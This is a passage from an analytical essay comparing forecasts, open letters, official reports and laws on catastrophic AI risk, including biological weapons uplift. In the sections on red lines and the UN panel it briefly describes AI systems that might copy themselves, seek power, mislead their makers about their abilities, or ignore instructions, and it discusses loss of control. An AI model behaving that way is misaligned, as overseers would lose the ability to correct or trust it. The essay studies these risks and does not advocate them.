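Some experts also seem to have counted ordinary losses toward the threshold. One commented that cyberattacks involving AI already do far more than $20 billion of damage a year, and treated $20 billion as the catastrophic level, presumably by spreading the $100 billion threshold over five years. A comment about AI scams uses the same figure. On this reading, a steady stream of small thefts can amount to a catastrophe. After a pilot, the researchers had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks were causing more than $10 billion of damage a year.

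The 21 per cent can't serve as an estimate of the risk from AI-assisted biological weapons, because the weapons category also includes malicious software, autonomous weapons, explosives, and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. An expert who expected ruinous cyberattacks and no biological attacks could have given the category a high rating. The published comments suggest that many of the experts were thinking about cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues chose five comments to illustrate the category, partly for how well they represented the panel. Four are about cyberattacks or cybercrime, and the fifth mentions biology only in passing.

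The panel's scattered choices of top concerns have the same limitation. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 per cent and large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1 per cent. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 per cent, so the leading risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

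The study's most quoted finding is that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining these estimates into a single figure. The risks are not independent, because some of the categories overlap and competition between developers could make several of the other risks more likely. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent.

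Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk management frameworks. A regulator who believed that figure would have good reason to act on it. However, the guidelines the researchers cite are for dams, where engineers can draw on records of past failures. They describe their own numbers as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

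### The LEAP forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 tournament, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophes of two sizes, and it published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

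The smaller catastrophe was an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put its probability at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the median member of the public at 35 per cent. Assuming such an event does occur, experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035.

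Multiplying the experts' medians (a quarter of 62 per cent) gives a rough estimate of about 16 per cent by 2031 for an AI-driven event of any type, with 50 deaths enough to qualify. The Delphi panel gave 21 per cent to weapons and cyberattacks alone, over a slightly shorter period and with a threshold of a million deaths. Both studies used the same financial threshold. The Delphi panel may have been more worried, but it could also count losses that build up gradually, and harms to democracy or privacy that cause no deaths and have no monetary value.

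Gradual losses alone could account for much of the difference. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so five years at that rate would come to about $100 billion. Much of this crime doesn't require AI. The median LEAP expert expected annual losses to reach $46 billion by 2031 even if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. Someone who attributed a good part of those losses to AI and added them up over the years would consider a financial catastrophe on the Delphi scale quite likely.

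LEAP's larger catastrophe was the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, with AI as the cause. The institute asked for conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume some stated event has happened. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

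- by 2030, 0.08 per cent with slow progress and 1 per cent with rapid progress
- by 2050, 1 per cent and 5 per cent
- by 2100, 2 per cent and 10 per cent.

Combining these answers into an overall probability requires judging how likely each scenario is. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a one-in-four chance and otherwise expects slow progress would put the overall probability for 2100 at 4 per cent (a quarter of 10 per cent plus three-quarters of 2 per cent). Quoting the 10 per cent alone would leave out the assumption that progress is rapid.

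The scenario probabilities have caused confusion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its wording of an earlier result. It had asked people to predict a later judgement about AI progress, but reported their answers as direct forecasts of that progress.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing protective rules.

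The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow. Those who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so one without AI is hard to imagine. This makes the share difficult to compare with estimates for other dangers. If a war or an epidemic counts as AI-related whenever AI contributed, AI's share will rise as people use it more widely, even if the total risk stays the same.

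LEAP also asked forecasters how the smaller type of event would happen. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Deliberate weaponisation of AI by people ranked lower, alongside transport accidents.

LEAP's low ranking of weaponisation is compatible with the idea that biological weapons are the most accepted danger, because the question set a low threshold of 50 deaths. A train crash or a hospital network failure could kill that many people, but a self-spreading pathogen is one of the few things that might kill 800 million. A forecaster could therefore rank weaponisation low among the causes of 50 deaths and high among the causes of 800 million. The ranking is good evidence about which AI disaster people expect first, but weak evidence about which they think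 would be the worst.

Some of the harms that worried the Delphi panel need not kill anyone. LEAP covered one of them by asking forecasters how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, by the classification LEAP used. The median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that two of the other eight would join them if AI progress is rapid. The same experts gave a lower chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2100.

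### The 2022 tournament and the place of biology

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, is the best-known attempt to compare these dangers at their most severe. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median domain expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

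The participants also compared AI with nuclear war and biological threats. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters, specialists in each danger and experts on other subjects all rated biological threats the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.8 per cent for an engineered pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity and 0.01 per cent for one that causes extinction. The biological-risk experts' median estimates were 3 per cent and 1 per cent.

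The tournament had only 14 biological-risk experts, eight of them graduate students, and seven of the 14 completed the final survey. Williams cautions against treating the group as representative of the field, because the organisers had recruited some experts through organisations that study existential risk. The organisers also feared that participants would write down dangerous ideas, so they kept the questions about biological catastrophe and extinction out of the team discussions. As a result, the experts never had to defend their forecasts on these questions to the superforecasters.

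The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was a 10.25 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of the world's people, or over 80 million. Yet their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. They might have expected most of the danger to come after 2050 or from accidents. Williams suggests that they may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself, or may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of specific routes.

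The teams discussed less extreme biological threats, and many forecasters doubted that biological weapons had much strategic value, arguing that they are hard to aim and expensive to develop, and that attackers have simpler ways to kill. Others replied that new technology might make the weapons cheaper, and that a few attackers might want to kill indiscriminately. Teams disagreed about how hard it would be to make a sufficiently lethal and contagious pathogen.

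The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release, so its low ranking of biology reflects opinion before most people had used a capable chatbot. The tournament also treated AI and biology as separate risks. A forecaster who thought AI would help terrorists cause an epidemic could have raised the estimate for AI, for engineered pathogens, or for both. The ranking shows that forecasters in 2022 did not think biological catastrophe was the most likely danger, but it doesn't show how they would have rated an AI-assisted biological attack against, say, a power-seeking AI system.

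### AI safety leaders

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The lowest answer equalled the median that AI researchers gave to similar questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

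The question didn't mention AI, so the answers cover every cause, and at least one respondent was thinking of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. Others didn't count futures in which AI systems are in charge but human values still shape what happens as disempowerment.

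Critics of the survey pointed out that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, and that widely read papers for the meeting had argued for some of the priorities the respondents endorsed. One organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the papers. In any case, people who choose to work on preventing extinction seldom think it is very unlikely.

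The leaders' priorities did not simply follow from their estimates. A person can consider a danger serious and still prefer to work on one that fewer people are tackling. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, they slightly favoured putting less effort into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. One argued that the field should put less effort into AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it.

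### Why the numbers differ so much

The table compares the main forecasts. It includes those from a smaller project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. All the concerned participants were specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters.

| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Central estimate |
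|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk specialists | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from weapons and cyberattacks | 2025–2030 | 21% (12% with mitigation) |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | By 2050 | 70% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Public | The same | By 2050 | 35% |
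| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | AI-related death of over a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid) |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | The same | By 2100 | 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Domain experts | The same | By 2100 | 3% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Sceptical forecasters | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
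| Adversarial collaboration | Concerned experts | The same | By 2100 | 20% |
| Summit survey, 2026 | AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | By 2100 | 25% |

LEAP shows the effect of the threshold most clearly, because the same panel answered questions about both sizes of event within a few weeks. For 2050, its experts thought the smaller event was 62 times as likely as the larger one if progress is slow, and about 12 times as likely if progress is rapid. The difference in thresholds also explains much of the gap between the Delphi study's estimates and the tournament's. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament forecasts for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but for an event that killed at least 800 million people, compared with one million in the Delphi study.

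The choice of panel can matter as much. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' for the same outcome and date. The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how common either view is. But it does show that a research team could get almost any headline figure between 0.1 and 20 per cent by changing the mix of people it invited. The self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave even higher estimates than the safety leaders.

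Experts also disagree widely within panels. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to differences between people. So even a perfectly representative median would be a middle position that many of the experts reject.

Past forecasts don't settle whether superforecasters or domain experts are better at estimating the risk of extinction. Superforecasters have the better general record, and they usually give lower estimates of extinction. But in the tournament they gave an average probability of only 9.7 per cent to AI advances that later happened, against 24.6 per cent for domain experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve may well underestimate its dangers too. However, being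 right about test scores doesn't prove that someone is right about extinction, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record on the arrival of human-level AI.

The way a question presents small numbers can affect estimates more than the threshold for a catastrophe or the choice of panel. In an experiment, the tournament organisers asked college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 per cent in the ordinary format and 1 in 15 million when respondents saw examples of rare events and answered in odds. Because the organisers changed both things at once, it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference.

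The answer format and the examples could both matter. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, 1 looks very small, so a person who thinks "almost certainly not" may choose it without meaning one chance in a hundred. Reading about the odds of death by lightning gives people a more useful comparison, but the examples may also have pulled the answers down by suggesting that extinction belongs in a list of freak accidents. Neither version of the question shows what the graduates really believed. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director said of such numbers that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts".

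### Results that hold up better

Trained forecasters are probably less vulnerable to this effect than the public, and the tournament offers some evidence of this. Its superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.0018 per cent from a natural pathogen and 0.01 per cent from an engineered one, so they were evidently willing to give very small numbers. Their figure for AI was 0.38 per cent, 38 times their figure for engineered pathogens, so it is unlikely to be just the smallest number they could think of. It may still be far off, but the comparison between AI and engineered pathogens is more reliable, because the same people estimated both on the same scale.

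Comparisons between scenarios benefit in the same way. If answering in percentages led LEAP's experts to overstate small risks, it presumably did so for both slow and rapid progress. The fivefold difference by 2050 may therefore be more reliable than the estimates of 1 and 5 per cent behind it. The difference could still be wrong, because anyone who sees "slow" and "rapid" side by side can guess which is supposed to be worse. The Delphi panel's lower figures under mitigation have the same weakness. LEAP's experts did at least give a mechanism in their written reasons, which was that institutions need time to adapt.

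Forecasts for smaller events depend least on the choice of panel. In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight on extinction, but they nearly agree on LEAP's event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, where the superforecasters give the higher number. Both medians for that event are above 60 per cent, so the difficulty of estimating small odds does not apply. These two very different groups therefore agree fairly well that AI will probably cause a disaster of that size by 2050, though they disagree about how likely such harm is to become thousands or millions of times worse.

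The forecasts give less support to the view that biological weapons are the greatest AI danger. The tournament's participants ranked biology last of three, LEAP's forecasters put deliberate weaponisation in a lower tier, and the Delphi panel's high figure for weapons also covers cyberattacks. None of these studies estimated the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack, so they can't refute that view.

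## What open letters, official reports and laws agree on

People can sign an open letter without stating a probability, so those whose forecasts differ by a factor of hundreds can sign the same one. Since 2023, scientists, company leaders and politicians have signed several letters about the dangers of AI, official panels have reported on them, and legislators have passed laws about them. The letters range from a single sentence about extinction to a detailed proposal for checks on DNA orders.

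### Extinction, red lines and superintelligence

The best-known letter is a single sentence, published in May 2023 as the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that more than 350 people working in AI had signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called them part of a "historic coalition" that also included philosophers, economists and pandemic scientists. A post announcing the letter, *Statement on AI Extinction*, listed executives from Microsoft and Google "but notably not Meta". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief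 AI scientist, did not sign.

The signatories agreed that the risk should be a priority, but they did not have to accept any probability, date, cause or policy. The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’* (2023) pointed out that they had not made clear what might become extinct. The sentence mentions pandemics only as a comparison, so a signatory need not think that AI could help cause one. The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. They wrote in their introduction that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern.

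The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western scientists, have produced more specific texts. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed five red lines. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. Only the red line on weapons is mainly about human misuse. A later statement, from Shanghai in July 2025, was entirely about keeping AI systems aligned and under human control.

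The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite the Beijing statement as an example of scientific consensus. They launched the call at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026. Engineered pandemics come first in its list of dangers, followed by disinformation, manipulation, threats to national security, mass unemployment and human rights violations. It also warns that AI systems may become harder to control in the coming years.

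With a list that long, a biologist could sign because of pandemics and an economist because of unemployment. Both professions are well represented, including Jennifer Doudna and George Church from biology, and Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoğlu from economics. The organisers say that the campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line and that their answers to common questions may not reflect every signatory's views. The published signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, but not the chief executives of those companies.

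The organisers also report that the same six subjects came up independently at each workshop they held after the launch: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This is weak evidence of consensus, because people who attend a workshop on red lines have probably read the earlier lists. Biological weapons are also only part of one of the six subjects.

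In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement with a much stronger demand. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines as AI "vastly more capable than humans". According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The accompanying text mentions national security and extinction but not biological weapons.

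More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, politicians from left and right, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not among the signatories at the launch. All three had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, which said the risk deserved priority, but this remedy would have stopped their companies' main project.

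### The June 2026 letter on DNA screening

The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (4 June 2026) is the only one of these letters devoted to biology. Its signatories want the US Congress to make synthesis screening compulsory.

The signatories want Congress, in its current session, to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. Makers of the machines that produce DNA would have similar duties. Sellers would also keep records of orders so that investigators could trace a threat that screening missed, even if no single order had looked suspicious. The signatories add that knowing orders can be traced may deter would-be attackers. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, and an industry consortium has coordinated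 those efforts since 2009. The signatories also suggest that states consider similar rules, based on existing federal and industry guidelines so that the laws don't conflict.

The signatories' central claim about AI is that there is "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers which have kept biological weapons from bad actors "will meaningfully erode". They give no probability, and the claim is only about knowledge, so a signatory could believe that obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work will remain hard. They state as fact that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but they describe the evidence about present-day threats as "genuinely mixed".

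Some press reports made the letter sound stronger than it was. The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026), in Fortune, said the executives were warning Congress that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* said the signatories called screening one of the most effective biosecurity measures, when they had called it one of the "best understood and least disruptive".

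The range of signatories is unusually wide. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, which had been absent in 2023. The heads of the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, along with the chair of the industry consortium. The scientists include David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins, and many virologists, geneticists and biosecurity specialists. Several former US defence and biosecurity officials signed too. Nobody from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is on the list, but the organisers did not publish the names of people who declined, so it is unknown whether anyone there refused.

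Sayash Kapoor and Amodei both signed the letter. Kapoor co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that superintelligence is a poor guide to policy. Amodei has often warned of catastrophe, but both could sign because, in the letter's words, support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Scientists and governments knew about the weakness in the DNA supply chain long before chatbots existed.

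The letter praises "the legislative efforts currently underway" without naming a bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the letter's organisers want Congress to pass the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026. The bill would require sellers to screen both orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products. Congress was still considering it when the letter appeared. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank that organised the letter with the Institute for Progress, called the aim "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial".

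The new duties proposed in the letter would all fall on companies that make DNA or the machines that produce it. The letter asks for no rules on AI models, such as requirements that developers test them for dangerous biological knowledge, restrict access to them, delay their release or pay for harm they contribute to. It is therefore good evidence that the signatories agree on one remedy, but it gives little indication of whether they would accept limits on AI itself. Some of them have publicly argued on opposite sides of that question.

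### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders commissioned a series of scientific reports at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reviews research published before December 2025. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, nominated experts to advise on it. The United States commented on drafts but declined to back the final version.

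Government backing did not mean that everyone involved accepted every finding. The advisers from those countries gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, who chaired it, or of any writer, adviser or government. The authors acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points" but don't say who or about what. The disagreements they describe in detail are among experts in general. Kapoor was one of the writers, and the senior advisers included Hinton and Thomas Dietterich, who criticized the AI Impacts survey.

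On biology, the authors are most confident about what AI systems can do. They write that the systems can provide detailed information relevant to making biological and chemical weapons, and match or exceed experts on many tests of such knowledge. But they see "substantial uncertainty" about how much this raises the overall risk, and call the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". They add that several developers introduced safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons.

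Experts disagree on two points about biological risks. Some argue that novices still face serious obstacles in acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly enables people with little training or makes trained people more efficient. The answer affects the size of the risk, because far more people lack the training than have it.

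The report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts think even human extinction is plausible. Others consider such outcomes implausible because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring them will notice dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

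They judged that the AI systems of 2025 showed "early signs" of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible. For example, the systems could not yet work alone on complex plans for long enough. AI has advanced quickly since then, so this part of the report is more out of date than the rest.

The authors are uncertain about both biological misuse and loss of control, but in different ways. They describe a dispute in biology about how much a known ability adds to a known threat, while for loss of control experts also disagree about whether the danger could ever become real. This gives some support to the idea that biological misuse is more widely accepted. However, the authors never compare the probability or severity of the two. They also describe evidence of real harm from cyberattacks, which criminals and groups linked to governments already carry out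 with AI's help, so cyberattacks would rank above both if documented harm were the test of acceptance.

### The United Nations panel

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI with 40 members from every region of the world. It released its first findings on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) announced that a comprehensive report would follow in 2027. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the findings represent "a broad consensus", but no member is expected to endorse every point.

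The panel warns that AI abilities are improving faster than methods of managing risk, and that the gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its examples of misuse by people with little expertise are fraud, social engineering, cyberattack, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. It devotes a two-page case study to cyberattack, with examples of decades-old software flaws that AI systems found, but says much less about biology.

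The panel lists biological and chemical misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups among the subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". Its members accept that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents. But they consider the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "poorly understood". The panel's mandate excludes military matters, so its findings don't cover state weapons programmes.

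The panel writes that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. Its language here is firmer than its language about biological attack, but the claims are of different kinds, since the members can observe that a safeguard is missing more easily than they can estimate how often its absence would cause a catastrophe.

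Experts can also agree to study a danger without agreeing that it is likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. A researcher who doubts that risk might still support such research, since it could show that the fear is unfounded.

### Company frameworks and laws

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. The UN panel points out that the companies set the thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

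The table compares the 2025 versions of three of these frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI and two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The table uses the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought it closer to SB 53.

| Text | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Other dangers |
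|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with chemical weapons | Yes | Partly, through AI that improves itself | None with a threshold |
| Anthropic | Yes, with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Under review, without a threshold | Partly, through AI that automates AI research | None with a threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Harmful manipulation |
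| EU code of practice | Yes, with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Harmful manipulation |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an AI acting without such oversight |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Only as a crime by an AI acting without meaningful human intervention | Only through such crimes | Other serious crimes of that kind |

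Biological weapons are the only one of the three dangers that every text covers explicitly and without qualification, which is modest evidence that they are the most widely accepted. But the texts always list them with chemical weapons, and usually with radiological and nuclear weapons too. Most of the texts also treat cyberattack and loss of control as comparably serious. OpenAI's framework, for example, commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches the framework's highest level of cyberattack ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. These lists show that their writers thought each danger worth preparing for, but they do not rank the dangers.

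SB 53 treats weapons differently from cyberattacks in one respect. Under the Californian law, a model can pose a catastrophic risk by giving a person expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Cyberattacks count only when the AI acts without meaningful human oversight, so the law's definition leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs, the crime that AI already assists most visibly. Legislators had to bargain over the text with companies and campaigners, so the definition shows what they could agree to regulate and is a poor guide to which danger scientists consider most probable.

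### What a signature shows

A signature is evidence of a belief only if people who hold the belief are more likely to sign than people who don't. Suppose half the experts in a field think an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility, and 60 per cent of them sign a vaguely worded letter, along with 40 per cent of the rest. Knowing only that an expert signed raises the chance that she holds the belief from 50 to just 60 per cent. If the letter instead supported a rule that would harm the signatories' own work, and only 20 per cent of the believers and 2 per cent of the rest signed, the chance would rise to 91 per cent.

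The extinction statement is close to the first case, since even someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign it. People also sign to help a coalition, support a colleague or get a neglected subject discussed. These motives aren't dishonest, but they make a signature weaker evidence of what the signer expects to happen. The American geneticists who hid their disagreements about radiation in 1956 had a similar motive.

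Company leaders may also have commercial reasons for signing. They might hope for rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow, though a public warning can bring lawsuits and hostility. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence than those of university scientists who know the same technology.

Open letters also don't show what people who didn't sign believe, because a letter, unlike a survey, has no response rate. The 350 or so original signatories of the extinction statement could be nearly everyone who agreed with it, or a small part of a large majority, most of whom nobody asked. A longer list wouldn't settle the matter. The 50,000 signatures against superintelligence came from the public as well as from experts, and people who support its development had no equivalent way to register their view.

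The best reply to these doubts is that some of the agreement is hard to explain without a shared belief. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta compete for the same customers and staff, and none of them gains from repeating a rival's exaggerations. Marketing is therefore an unlikely reason for their leaders to agree with academic critics and former defence officials that AI could weaken a barrier to biological weapons. The company leaders were also acknowledging a danger in their own products.

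This reply has some force for the June 2026 letter, but less than the list of famous rivals suggests. The AI companies share an interest in a rule whose costs fall on another industry. The DNA makers would bear those costs, which makes their support more impressive, although firms that already screen might welcome a law that imposes the same expense on cheaper competitors. The most persuasive signatures may be those of laboratory scientists, who order synthetic DNA for their research, would have to put up with the checks, and have no competitors to burden. Even so, they could support screening while thinking that AI adds little to the danger.

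Safeguards that a company pays for are better evidence of its beliefs than its leader's signature on an open letter. Filters on biological questions cost money to build and run, and they sometimes block legitimate researchers. A company that installs them presumably takes the risk seriously, but it may also want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and its decision doesn't show how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

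Many of these documents also share authors and supporters. Bengio signed the extinction statement, the Beijing statement and the call for red lines, chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, also signed the call for red lines, and at least two more members of the UN panel were senior advisers to Bengio's report. People with relevant expertise are bound to be involved in several of these documents, and each document went through its own discussion or review. But treating the documents as separate confirmations of the same danger means counting some people's opinions several times.

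## The argument that AI makes biological attacks easier

The signatories of the June 2026 letter think AI could weaken the knowledge barriers to biological weapons. Even if it does, the probability of a catastrophe also depends on how many people want to start an epidemic, what else would stop them and how far the disease would spread.

### What uplift means

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than they could with only the internet, books and any other help available. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, even if its answers look alarming.

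Researchers compare two similar groups, one with access to an AI system and one without, because the same person can't do a task for the first time both with and without AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that defines uplift by this comparison and sets its capability threshold at "material uplift", but doesn't specify how large a material uplift would be.

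The choice of task also matters, because a person could write a much better plan with AI and be no better at carrying it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates knowledge-based uplift, such as a better written plan, from real uplift, which means better work in a laboratory.

Uplift also differs between novices and trained people. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, imagines an AI system that helps people make a known virus. The system would raise the share who could succeed from 1 to 11 per cent among science graduates and from 20 to 40 per cent among biologists with laboratory doctorates. The biologists would gain more percentage points, but only about 150,000 of them worldwide have enough money to try, compared with 20 million graduates.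 The system would therefore add 30,000 capable biologists and 2 million capable graduates.

### Language models and biological design tools

Language models learn mainly from text and can explain, plan and advise, while biological design tools learn from biological data and propose new proteins or other biological designs. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models mainly let more people do what only specialists can do now, while design tools mainly raise the maximum harm, because they might let specialists make something worse than any natural disease. If language models also made the design tools easy to use, many more people could cause that greater harm.

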